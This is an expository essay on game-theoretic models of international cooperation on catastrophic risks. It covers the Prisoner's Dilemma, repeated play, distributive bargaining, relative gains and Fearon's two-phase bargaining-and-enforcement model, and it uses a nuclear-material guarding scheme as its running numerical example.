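# Distributive conflict and defection in international cooperation on catastrophic risks

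## Shared goods and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Governments cooperate on catastrophic risks to reduce dangers that none of them can guard against alone, such as theft of bomb material, pandemics, severe climate change and accidents with advanced artificial intelligence. Cooperation can stall for two reasons even when every government would gain from its success. One is defection, in which a government breaks an agreement or leaves the work to others. The other is distributive conflict, in which governments all want an agreement but disagree about which one, because each candidate treaty distributes the burdens and benefits differently. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, reviewed about fifteen years of research and found that scholars had focused mostly on defection, which they studied through a single game, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

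### A good that nobody can be shut out of

Nuclear-material protection means guarding, accounting for and consolidating highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium to prevent theft. When one state guards its stocks well, terrorists have fewer places to steal from, and every city they might attack is safer, including cities in states that spent nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good because no one can exclude others from it and one party's benefit does not reduce anyone else's.

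A state that is protected whether or not it pays has a reason to free-ride, that is, to let others pay. It may do this even if it bears no ill will and fully accepts the threat assessment.

Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), called public goods in this strict sense rare between states, because cooperating states can often exclude those that do not cooperate. Members of a trade agreement, for example, can deny its low tariffs to outsiders. Nuclear material is a harder case than trade because states that keep terrorists from building a bomb cannot exclude outsiders from the benefit.

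### Why each state holds back

Suppose that two states, A and B, each decide whether to guard their material. Guarding costs a state 3. It also produces 2 units of safety for A and 2 for B, whichever of them does the guarding. If both guard, each receives 4 in safety, pays 3, and is left with 1. If only A guards, A receives 2 and pays 3, for a result of −1, while B receives 2 and pays nothing. If neither guards, both get 0. A table that lists these results for every combination of choices is a payoff matrix (A's payoff stands first):

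| | B guards | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A guards** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B guards, A gets 1 by guarding and 2 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −1 by guarding and 0 by holding back. Either way, A does better by 1 if it holds back, because guarding means it spends 3 to get only 2 units of safety for itself. The other 2 units go to B, and A doesn't count them. B faces the same payoffs, so both hold back and end with 0.

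That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Moving from the lower right cell to the upper left would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The move would help both states, but neither can make it by itself.

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Oye illustrated the Prisoner's Dilemma with the story that gives the game its name. Police hold two prisoners and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each prisoner would most prefer to inform alone, then for both to stay silent, then for both to inform, and would least prefer to stay silent while the other informs. Any situation in which both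 players rank the outcomes this way is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the exact payoffs. Lipson noted that it is the only two-player game in which each player has a choice that is best whatever the other does, yet those choices leave both worse off than they could have been.

### The answer from repeated dealings

The Prisoner's Dilemma suited the pessimism of realists, who hold that states must look after themselves because international politics takes place under anarchy, meaning the absence of any government above states. As Fearon described the debate, realists already accepted that states cooperate when they face a common enemy or need a common telecommunications standard. They thought cooperation much harder in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because states hold back when no world police force exists to punish them for it. They also implied that such situations were more common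 and more fundamental.

A group of American political scientists replied in the first half of the 1980s. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, asked when self-interested parties would cooperate without a central authority, and modelled the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma played repeatedly by pairs of players. Repetition changes the players' incentives because a player who defects in one round can be punished in a later one. The simplest way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move.

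Suppose A and B in the guarding example face their choice every year, and let *w* be the weight A gives next year's payoffs relative to this year's. If A holds back this year, it gains 1. But B, playing tit-for-tat, then holds back next year, and A loses the 2 units of safety that B's guarding would have brought. That loss is worth 2*w* to A today, so holding back benefits A only if 2*w* is less than 1, or *w* is below one half. A government that values next year's safety at nine tenths of this year's will therefore guard without a world government forcing it to.

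Political scientists call this weight on later dealings the shadow of the future. It shrinks when leaders doubt that the dealings will continue or when they are impatient, and Oye's example of an impatient leader is one in a final term of office. Game theorists had also objected that if both sides know which round is the last, neither has any reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Oye thought the objection mattered little in international relations, because governments do not generally know when their last dealing will come. That seems right for neighbours with permanent borders and nuclear stocks that will outlast any cabinet.

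Retaliation also depends on detection. Suppose B detects only six of every ten lapses by A. A's expected loss from a lapse falls from 2*w* to 1.2*w*, and A must now give next year a weight of at least 0.83 for guarding to be worthwhile. If B detects fewer than half, no amount of patience is enough. Oye added that the parties may disagree about what counts as a lapse. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had very different ideas of what would violate the terms of détente. Even a government that sees a clear breach may be unable to respond, since domestic arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon just because the rival has cancelled one.

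Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that international regimes, the rules and procedures around which governments' expectations settle in a given field, can help even self-interested governments to cooperate. Written rules define what a breach is, and inspection and reporting make breaches visible. Regular meetings give governments a reason to expect further dealings. Dividing a large exchange into smaller ones also lengthens the shadow of the future, an idea Oye took from Thomas Schelling and Axelrod. Both sides are less tempted to cheat on a deal of thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil if they break it into a series of payments and deliveries. Shorter commitments help with guarding in the same way. A government that weighs next year at 0.9 weighs the year ten years off at only about 0.35. If A and B committed themselves for a decade at a time and could answer a breach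 only in the next decade, the same government would hold back.

A state can also link a one-time issue to an ongoing one. In Oye's monetary example, a government that fears a single damaging devaluation by a partner can threaten to retaliate in trade, where the two interact continually.

### Why the answer persuaded, and where it strains

The argument was hard for realists to dismiss, largely because it started from their own premises. Axelrod, Keohane and Oye assumed selfish states, anarchy and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and derived cooperation from them without relying on friendship between states or a future world government. Keohane also distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each party's self-interested policy already suits the others and no coordination is needed. On his definition, cooperation takes place only where policies actually or potentially conflict and governments adjust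 them.

The theory could also explain why states cooperate in some cases and not in others, which the claim that anarchy prevents cooperation could not. Jervis (1978) had already used the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting others brings little gain, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. The theory also addressed a worry at the time that the main economic regimes, which the United States had built after 1945, would fail as its lead shrank. Keohane argued that regimes could outlast the dominance of the state that set them up because they are easier to maintain than to create.

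Oye cited laboratory experiments in which people cooperated substantially more often when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. During the First World War, small units in opposing trenches reached tacit truces in defiance of their high commands. Neither case involves governments negotiating a treaty, but both show that reciprocity can work between parties with no affection for each other and no common authority that wants them to cooperate.

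The argument is weakest when many states are involved. In a guarding game with twenty players, where guarding still subtracts 3 from a state's own payoff and adds 2 units of safety for every state, itself included, each state would receive 37 if all guarded and 38 if it alone held back. General cooperation now yields much more, but the gain from holding back is still 1. Retaliation also becomes less targeted, because a state that leaves its own plutonium unguarded to punish one shirker endangers eighteen states that did nothing wrong. Oye warned that conditional retaliation in large groups can spread defection instead of containing it. Lipson made the related point that Axelrod's results apply to players who can single out the partner they punish, and do not cover public goods as such. The proof that reciprocity works for a pair does not carry over to a public good with many contributors.

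Oye's remedies for the problem of large numbers of states were collective enforcement, which lets the group punish only the violator, and smaller groups. His example of collective enforcement was CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan limited exports of militarily useful technology to the Soviet Union. The members agreed on a list of which sales would count as defection, so they avoided quarrels over everything else. Smaller groups usually produce smaller gains, and they fail outright for some purposes, such as embargoes, because a single supplier outside the group can sell the target what it needs.

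A second problem with relying on repetition matters more for catastrophes than for tariffs. Repetition helps only if each round leaves conditions much the same for the next, which Oye called a quite restrictive condition. Military budgets roughly meet it, but a successful surprise attack does not, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards. Guarding nuclear material falls somewhere between the two. The decision to pay for guards recurs each year, so a partner can respond to a lapse the following year, unless somebody has stolen enough material for a bomb in the meantime.

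### What the matrix settles in advance

The analysis so far concerns whether states will keep to cooperation once they know what it involves. The matrix gives each state two policies, "guard" and "hold back", and whoever draws it has already decided what guarding consists of and what each side pays. Real governments would have to decide whose security standard applies, who inspects, and whether the richer state helps the poorer one pay. In the example, guarding by both costs 6 in total, and nothing in the danger itself requires a division into 3 and 3. If A paid 3.5 and B paid 2.5, A would end with 0.5 and B with 1.5, and both would still prefer that to the 0 they get without cooperation. A and B might well quarrel over how to divide the cost, but the matrix leaves no room for this because its only cell for mutual cooperation already fixes each state's share.

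Doubts about the model arose while the theory was still taking shape. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), Wagner argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem scholars had used them to explain. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their places. Each would rather share the stag than chase a rabbit alone, but will go after the rabbit if he doubts the others. Scholars had used both games to argue that much conflict comes from anarchy rather than aggressive governments, and Wagner thought the games were a poor foundation for that claim. According to Lipson, Wagner showed that cooperation can arise even in a single play of a game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided the players must make an indefinite sequence of moves and so can respond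 to each other before the game ends.

Oye turned the warning into a rule of diagnosis. Analysts should check whether the parties have any common interest before explaining a conflict, and whether anyone was tempted to cheat before explaining cooperation. The guarding example shows how narrow the dilemma can be when the cost stays at 3 but the safety that each state's effort brings to both varies. If that safety is worth more than 3 to the state providing it, that state will guard whatever others do. If it is worth less than 1.5, both states are worse off guarding together than not guarding at all. They face a Prisoner's Dilemma only between those values. A well-guarded stockpile may therefore not be evidence of successful reciprocity, and a government may guard its stockpile badly because it sees little danger.

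Wagner proposed looking for better models of how states enforce agreements under anarchy, expecting them to help explain why cooperation comes more easily in some fields than in others. How states choose an agreement is a separate question, which others came closer to addressing. Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) objected to the "mistaken tendency" to treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as the single problem of cooperation, and examined coordination games, some of which have several cooperative outcomes that the players rank differently. Keohane wrote that governments look for bargains that benefit all parties, "though not necessarily equally". The theorists knew that states haggle, but the game at the centre of their theory did not include haggling. In Fearon's reading, many scholars went on to use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of bargaining, when it properly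 describes the enforcement of one particular agreement that each side is tempted to break.

The Prisoner's Dilemma begins after the terms of cooperation have been settled, so it leaves out the bargaining over them. This omission could be harmless if governments usually agree on terms without much trouble, because a treaty designer can then take the terms as given and concentrate on inspection and retaliation. But if agreement is difficult, a treaty may fail before anyone has had the chance to cheat, and better inspection will not save it. The terms might also affect who cheats later. In Fearon's model, the long shadow of the future that discourages states from cheating might also make them bargain harder over the terms.

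## What distributive conflict is, and how to tell it from defection

Governments can fail to cooperate even when none of them intends to cheat. Suppose two governments, A and B, could run a joint programme to find and recover stolen nuclear material. It would cost 8 and be worth 6 to each of them. Neither would fund it alone, but together they would gain 12, or 4 after costs. Their officials have drafted two plans. In one, A pays 5 and B pays 3, so A ends with 1 and B with 3. The other swaps the payments, so A ends with 3 and B with 1. Without a deal there is no programme and both get 0.

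This is a distributive conflict because A and B disagree over which of several agreements to adopt, though both prefer any of them to no agreement. Neither government is tempted to defect, because the programme cannot run without both payments. If A signed the plan it likes less and then withheld its payment of 5, the programme would stop and A's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

### The Battle of the Sexes

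Game theorists call this situation the Battle of the Sexes, after the story of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see a ballet or a boxing match. Each would rather sit through the other's choice than go out alone. For the joint programme the payoffs are these (A's stands first):

| | B signs "A pays 5, B pays 3" | B signs "A pays 3, B pays 5" |
|---|---|---|
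| **A signs "A pays 5, B pays 3"** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A signs "A pays 3, B pays 5"** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, and both players would prefer a different outcome. The Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria in which the players' choices match, and the difficulty is choosing between them. Both are on the Pareto frontier, which means that no change from either one can help one player without hurting the other.

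That difficulty can leave both governments worse off. Suppose A and B must each sign a plan without knowing what the other will do, and each chooses at random. The only stable pattern is for each to sign its favourite plan three times in four. They then sign the same plan only three times in eight, and each averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by giving in at once. If they agreed to toss a coin and abide by the result, each would average 2.

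Fearon, following John Nash and Thomas Schelling, defines a bargaining problem in much the same way, as one in which the parties prefer any of several self-enforcing agreements to no agreement but rank them differently. He regards the Battle of the Sexes as a minimal model of the problem because it leaves out two features of real negotiations. Bargaining takes time, as the parties trade offers or hold out, hoping the other side will concede. Each side is also usually unsure of the least the other would accept, so each has a reason to bluff.

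### Why a better fallback buys better terms

A and B have more than two plans to choose from. Neither will pay more than the 6 that the programme is worth to it, so A could pay anything from 2 to 6, with B paying the rest. In 1950 Nash proposed a rule for selecting one division from such a range. Under this rule, the parties choose the division that gives the largest product of their gains, where each party's gain is its payoff minus what it would have without a deal. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, such as that the parties should leave no joint gain unused and that parties in identical positions should get identical results.

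If A pays 5 and B pays 3, their gains are 1 and 3, and the product is 3. If each pays 4, both gain 2 and the product is 4, the highest possible. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore an equal split.

Now suppose that B would have 1 without a deal, perhaps because it could run a small recovery scheme of its own. With equal payments, A still gains 2, but B gains only 1 over its fallback, so the product is 2. If A pays 4.5 and B pays 3.5, each gains 1.5 and the product is 2.25, the highest possible. This new solution leaves A with 1.5 and B with 2.5. B pays half a unit less because its no-agreement outcome is better, although the programme's cost and its value to each party have not changed.

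B gets better terms because it has less to lose if the talks collapse. A might hold out for equal payments while B holds out for the plan in which A pays 5. A gets 2 if it prevails, 1 if it gives in and 0 if the talks collapse, so it should accept up to a one-half risk of collapse. If B also gets 0 from a collapse, 3 from prevailing and 2 from giving in, it should accept a risk of no more than one third, so B gives way. But if B gets 1 from a collapse, it should also accept a risk of up to one half. Neither side then has more reason than the other to yield, and at the midpoint between their demands A pays 4.5 and B pays 3.5.

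This reasoning assumes that collapse is a real danger. If B could get its 1 only by walking out, A could point out that nobody leaves a deal worth 2 for a fallback worth 1. Nash's rule also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs. If they don't, B might claim a fallback of 1 when it has none, and A might do the same. If each insisted that it already had 2.5 without a deal, their claims would add up to more than the 4 available. The talks could then fail even though any division in the range would have suited both sides.

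### How scholars separated the two problems

Political scientists first assigned bargaining and cheating to different kinds of issue. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, governments acting separately reach an outcome they would all like to escape. They need what Stein called collaboration, which involves formal rules, monitoring for cheating and ways to secure compliance. In a dilemma of common aversions, governments all want to avoid some outcome, such as incompatible equipment, but may disagree about which alternative to adopt. Coordination is enough here, because a convention is self-enforcing once governments have settled on it. According to Fearon, Stein classed strategic arms talks and the International Coffee Agreement as collaboration,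 and product standards and air traffic conventions as coordination.

Stein called an agreement "self-enforcing" only if a party that breaks it is immediately harmed by its own act. The joint programme meets this standard because a government that withholds its payment loses the programme. Mutual guarding in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because the government that holds back loses only when its partner retaliates.

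Snidal developed the coordination model further in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*. He compared it with the Prisoner's Dilemma while varying the number of players, choices and repetitions, and how equally power was distributed. He concluded that the two problems have different implications for how formal, stable and adaptable institutions are, and for the role of a dominant state. He presented coordination as a complement to the Prisoner's Dilemma, not a replacement for it.

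Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that distributive conflict, not the temptation to cheat, had shaped international communications. In two of the four fields he compared, radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. No regime formed in either field, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

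Power was more evenly spread in radio spectrum allocation and telecommunications, and states did create regimes there. Until the 1970s for the spectrum and the 1980s for telecommunications, states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone, such as interference between stations on the same frequency, and had little to disagree about. New technologies then changed states' interests and bargaining power. States still wanted common rules but disagreed about which ones, and Krasner found that relative bargaining power mostly decided the result.

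Krasner thought that power explained the content of institutions in general better than the need to prevent cheating did. Scholars who treat cooperation as a way out of a bad equilibrium tend to look for clever designs, better information and closer monitoring, because every state can be made better off. But on the Pareto frontier, one state can gain only if another loses. Krasner still thought institutions were useful, since every state would have been worse off without them.

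Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, accepted that Krasner had documented real distributive conflict but doubted that the outcomes lay on the Pareto frontier. To prove that they did, Krasner would have had to show that there was no other regime all the states would have preferred, which is difficult in fields with so much strife and inefficiency. Sebenius's objection seems right, because the evidence that states fought over terms, though good, does not establish that they captured all the available joint gains.

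Sebenius also objected to sorting outcomes into "cooperation" and "defection", because governments can cooperate on terms that are worse for both than other terms they could have agreed on. Suppose A and B had a third option, exchanging reports of thefts, which would be worth 0.5 to each. A might bind itself to accept nothing beyond this exchange unless B agrees to pay 5 for the full programme. B would do better to accept, since it would get 1 instead of 0.5. But if B has also bound itself to accept nothing beyond the exchange unless A pays 5, both are stuck with exchanging reports. An observer who counts agreements would record a success, although each government gets at least 0.5 less than it would under either plan for the full programme.

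Sebenius saw power and knowledge as linked in bargaining, because governments have to discover possible joint gains while also competing for them. Fearon later rejected the choice between coordination and the Prisoner's Dilemma, arguing that most agreements involve bargaining first and enforcement afterwards.

### Relative gains

Distributive conflict is easy to confuse with a concern for relative gains, in which a state fears that its partner will gain more than it does and use the difference against it. Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in 1988 that this fear limits cooperation even when nobody cheats. In his formula, a state values a deal at its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff is larger. Under the plan that gives A 1 and B 3, the gap is 2, so A values the deal at 1 − 2*k*. If *k* is greater than one half, that value is negative and A prefers no programme.

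A government in a purely distributive dispute would still take the 1 if it had no better offer, because it wants more for itself and does not mind its partner's gain as such. Suppose A and B have agreed to pay 4 each, and a third country then offers B a bonus of 2. A still pays 4, so it has no reason to object if it cares only about its own payoff, but it does if it cares about relative gains.

Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal answered Grieco in separate articles in 1991. Powell traced the concern about a partner's gains to the threat of war. A state has reason to refuse a deal that favours its partner if the partner could later use its gains to attack and come out ahead. The concern weakens when fighting would do too much damage to be worthwhile. Snidal stressed the number of states. A partner's advantage can matter a great deal when there are only two, but in a larger group, a state that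 turns down a good bargain also falls behind everyone who accepts one. *Anarchy in international relations theory* (Powell, 1994) later reviewed the wider debate between neorealists and neoliberals.

Both replies suggest that relative gains should matter less for measures against nuclear theft than for arms control between two rivals. A state can't easily turn safety from terrorists into an advantage in war, though shared technology or the secrets that inspectors learn may be easier to exploit. Krasner and the relative-gains theorists cited each other in support, but Fearon called the association between their arguments "dubious". A and B can disagree over who gets 5 and who gets 3 even if neither cares what the other does with its payoff.

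### Mistrust, Chicken and Deadlock

Mistrust can also stop a deal that nobody wants to break. Suppose A and B have agreed to pay 4 each, but each must pay before it knows whether the other will. If both pay, each has a net gain of 2. If only A pays, it loses its 4 because the programme cannot run. A does best to pay if B pays and to keep its money if B does not, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. With these payoffs, A should pay only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pay.

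The governments agree on the best outcome here, so they have nothing to bargain over. Each needs assurance that the other will pay, which they could get by using an account that releases the money only when both shares have arrived. Stein suggested extradition treaties as an example of "assurance regimes", in which governments need only know what the others want to reach the outcome they all like best.

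The game of Chicken combines a quarrel over terms with a temptation to defect. It is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, though a crash is worse for both. Suppose a cheaper version of the programme costs 5, is still worth 6 to each government, and needs only one government to fund it. If A pays the full cost, A gets 1 and B gets 6. If they share the cost equally, each gets 3.5, and if neither pays, both get 0. Each would pay alone rather than see the programme fail, but would much prefer the other to pay.

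Stein saw two ways out of Chicken. The players can coordinate on one of the unequal outcomes, which are self-enforcing, or collaborate on the equal one. The equal outcome is not self-enforcing because a player who expects the other to cooperate can do better by defecting. As a result, scholars have classified the game differently. Fearon noted that Krasner grouped Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma, while most game theorists regard it as a coordination game with conflicting interests.

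In Deadlock, no available agreement is better for every party than no agreement. The guarding game becomes a Deadlock if each state's effort brings so little safety that both are better off when neither guards. The joint programme becomes one if B's fallback rises to 4.5, because no division of the 4 it yields could satisfy both. Even skilful negotiators cannot reach a deal unless they change what is on offer. They may also struggle to recognise a Deadlock, since a government bluffing for better terms will claim that no deal could suit it.

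Disputes in which one side needs an agreement much more than the other fall between an even-handed Battle of the Sexes and Deadlock. *International regulatory interaction* criticises the usual practice of modelling regulatory disputes as a Battle of the Sexes, because the game's symmetry implies that both states care equally about having a common rule. A state that hardly needs the rule can more easily refuse it, just as B can when its fallback is better.

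### Would perfect enforcement end the dispute?

One way to diagnose a stalled negotiation is to imagine that enforcement were perfect. Inspectors would detect every violation, cheating would always bring a penalty larger than the gain, and no government could benefit from the others' efforts without joining. The inspectors would enforce the signed terms but have no say in setting them. If the dispute would end under these conditions, it was about enforcement, but if the governments would still argue over what to sign, enforcement was at most part of the problem.

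In the guarding example from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state gains 1 by holding back, so any penalty above 1 will deter it if the penalty is sure to be applied. Perfect enforcement would also remove mistrust, since no state would need to fear contributing alone. But it would not help A and B choose between their two plans, because there is nothing to enforce until they agree on one.

A dispute that would persist even under perfect enforcement could still be a Deadlock or reflect a concern for relative gains. It is distributive if each government would accept the other's present offer, were it certain to be the last. Governments rarely reveal this honestly, so observers have to infer it from behaviour. A government that breaks an agreement usually hides it, whereas one that wants different terms has good reason to complain openly and say what it would accept instead.

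The test is harder to apply when a state cites unfairness to excuse free-riding. In the guarding game, suppose B, the poorer state, calls equal costs unfair and stops guarding until A agrees to the split of 3.5 and 2.5, which would give B 1.5. If A keeps guarding while they talk, B gets 2, so B benefits from the delay whether or not its complaint is sincere.

If enforcement were perfect, B could not free ride but could still object to the division of costs. If it would then sign on the terms it had asked for, that division was its real objection, whereas finding fault with its own proposal would show that fairness was a pretext. A can approximate this test by offering B exactly what it requested, with inspections added. A refusal would be evidence of a pretext, though not conclusive, because B might find the inspections themselves too burdensome. B can also have both motives. If it expects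 A to guard against the risk in any case, it can free ride without an agreement, so even a sincere B can hold out for better terms.

Suppose a government promises to guard its plutonium but will not admit foreign inspectors to a military site, saying they would learn its secrets. Others suspect that it means to cheat. To tell which is true, we can imagine an inspection that reveals only whether the plutonium is secure. Imagining perfect monitoring without that limit would beg the question, because monitoring is the burden in dispute. A government worried about secrets would accept the limited inspection, which would show that its objection was to the terms of cooperation, while one that wanted room to cheat would still refuse. Negotiators can try something similar by offering sealed instruments that show only whether the stock is intact.

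### Disagreement about what is fair

Governments in identical positions can settle a distributive conflict by choosing the fair division, but when their positions differ, ideas of fairness can recommend different divisions. Suppose a joint programme costs 8, and neither government has a fallback. If the programme is worth 6 to each, almost any idea of fairness recommends that each pay 4. If it is worth 7 to A and 5 to B, equal payments leave A with 3 and B with 1. Payments in proportion to benefit leave them with about 2.3 and 1.7. Equal net gains of 2 require A to pay 5 and B to pay 3. Each division leaves both governments better off than no deal, and a reasonable official could defend any of them.

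In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) analysed this difficulty for AI systems that different companies train separately and then send to negotiate with each other. Their taxonomy starts with pure coordination problems, in which the parties must match their choices but don't care which match they reach. In a bargaining problem, the parties rank the efficient outcomes differently. A bargaining problem is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs the parties can reach, they can also reach the pair with the payoffs swapped, and asymmetric otherwise.

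To compare ideas of fairness, Stastny and colleagues used welfare functions, which score each outcome by combining the parties' payoffs. An impartial function gives the same score when the parties swap places. In a symmetric Battle of the Sexes, all impartial functions recommend tossing a fair coin that both players can see, so the players have an obvious way to settle the matter. Their asymmetric example has one matching outcome worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and another worth 2 to each:

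| Outcome | Average payoffs | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second match | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin between them | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian, who maximises the total, chooses the first match. An egalitarian, who gives priority to whoever has least, chooses the second. Maximising the Nash product selects the coin. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such principles normative disagreement. The first player does best under the utilitarian rule and the second under the egalitarian one, and each can sincerely defend the principle that gives it more.

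Some claims of fairness fail on any principle. No impartial welfare function ranks payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10, because 1 and 11 has a lower total, a wider gap and a worse result for whoever has least. A party that demands 1 and 11 is seeking its own advantage. Impartiality can rule out some proposals without settling the choice among the rest.

Stastny and colleagues also tested learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation, and found that they typically failed in asymmetric bargaining problems. One test was a repeated version of the game in the table, in which neither player can gain from a mismatch, so temptation to defect cannot explain the failure. In another, two agents collected coins on a grid. Their total was highest when they always took certain coins together, but this benefited one agent more than the other. Under a principle that also counts inequality,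 the disadvantaged agent can sometimes take a coin for itself without retaliation. An agent that follows the utilitarian principle and plays a form of tit-for-tat will treat the same act as defection and punish it, and better detection would only make that punishment more reliable.

They proposed to remedy this by making agents "norm-adaptive", able to follow different principles in different circumstances. This increased cooperation significantly, but it could not remove a trade-off between cooperating robustly and avoiding exploitation. An agent that will accept any reasonable principle can reach agreement with more partners, but it also gives each partner a reason to insist on the principle that favours them.

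## How bargaining over terms interacts with enforcement

Fearon argued that in nearly every field of international cooperation, governments must first choose an agreement and then keep it. He allowed a few exceptions, such as air traffic guidelines, which are largely self-enforcing. There are almost always several ways to write an arms, trade or environmental treaty, and most of them give somebody a reason to cheat later. If so, arms control resembles a coordination game during the talks and a Prisoner's Dilemma after the signing, and it is a mistake to ask which of the two it is.

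The question had also proved hard to answer. An analyst who matches a case to a two-by-two game must decide what "cooperate" and "defect" mean in it, and how each government ranks the four outcomes. Cooperation theory gave no guidance on these rankings, so the resulting explanations rested mostly on the analyst's assumptions. Fearon suspected that the games were bad models of the choice leaders face. He proposed a single model in which two states first bargain over terms and then face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

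### A model in two phases

Suppose A and B could guard their nuclear material under a joint scheme worth 1 a year in total. A deal *z* gives A a share *z* of that benefit and B the remaining 1 − *z*. The only deals available are *x*, which gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, and *y*, which gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. Until they agree on one, their material stays poorly guarded, so A loses *c*₁ a year and B loses *c*₂. Both losses are 0.2 in this example.

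In the first phase they fight a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. When one does, the deal the other wanted takes effect. Fearon chose this form because international crises, arms talks and trade rounds often look like it.

In the second phase, each government receives its share as long as both cooperate. A government that secretly stops cooperating gets *a* per year, which is more than any deal could give it, while its partner suffers a loss. The partner takes time Δ, the detection lag, to notice and respond. After that, neither cooperates again, and both go back to losing 0.2 per year. This response, called a grim trigger, is harsher than tit-for-tat, but Fearon used it only for convenience, and none of his main results depends on it.

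Both governments discount later payoffs at a rate *r*. With *r* at 0.10, a payoff next year counts about nine tenths as much as the same payoff this year. When *r* is smaller, later payoffs count for more, which is called a longer shadow of the future.

### When a deal will hold

If A keeps its word under deal *z*, it receives *z* a year indefinitely, which is worth *z*/*r* today. If it cheats, it receives *a* a year until B responds and loses *c*₁ a year from then on. Payoffs that begin when B responds carry a weight of e^(−*r*Δ), so cheating is worth

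[*a*(1 − e^(−*r*Δ)) − *c*₁e^(−*r*Δ)] / *r*

A keeps the deal if *z*/*r* is at least this large. Multiplying by *r* and rearranging gives *r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)], where ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation for B is the same, with *c*₂ in place of *c*₁ and 1 − *z* in place of *z*. The deal holds only if neither government wants to cheat, so the full condition is

*r*Δ ≤ the smaller of ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)] and ln[(*a* + *c*₂)/(*a* − (1 − *z*))]

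The more impatient governments are, the faster their partners must catch cheating to deter it. Detection can be slower if a government would gain less from cheating or lose more from the collapse of cooperation.

The terms of a deal also affect how easily it can be enforced. Let *a* be 5 and *r* be 0.10. Under deal *x*, A would comply even if B took 1.9 years to respond to cheating. B would lose only 0.3 a year if the deal failed, so it would cheat if A took much longer than one year to respond. An equal split would hold with a response lag of up to about 1.4 years. So when two states would suffer equally from failure, lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the state with the worse share is more tempted to cheat.

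A state that would lose more from a breakdown will tolerate worse terms. If B lost 1 a year without cooperation instead of 0.2, it would keep to deal *x* with a lag of up to 2.4 years. A state that would lose little from a breakdown may honour only deals that favour it. Its partner then has nothing to bargain over, because the deal the partner prefers could not last.

### How long governments hold out

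If both deals would hold, A and B each gain from getting the one they prefer. For A, getting *x* instead of *y* is worth an extra 0.4 a year, which has a present value of 0.4/0.10, or 4, when *r* is 0.10. Each year of waiting leaves A 0.5 worse off than conceding, because A forgoes the 0.3 it would get by conceding and bears the loss of 0.2. Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if B has about a one-in-eight chance of conceding each year. B's position mirrors A's.

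In any equilibrium where both may wait, each concedes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between giving in and holding out. The two rates here add up to one quarter a year, so the average wait is four years. The general formula for the expected delay, if nobody concedes at the start, is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

If the discount rate *r* falls to 0.05, the prize doubles to 8, while each side still loses 0.5 per year of waiting. Each side is then willing to hold out even if the other is half as likely to concede in a given year, so the average wait doubles to eight years. The wait is shorter when the two deals are closer together. If they give A either 0.6 or 0.4, the average wait at the same discount rate is 3.3 years.

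| Share for A under the two deals | Discount rate *r* | Longest detection lag at which both deals hold (*a* = 5) | Average delay if nobody concedes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.0 years | 4 years |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.0 years | 8 years |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |

Greater patience helps A and B enforce a deal but makes them slower to reach one. Suppose the original two deals are on offer and cheating takes eighteen months to detect. At a discount rate of 0.10, neither deal would hold. At 0.05, both would hold, but A and B could expect to argue for eight years over which to adopt.

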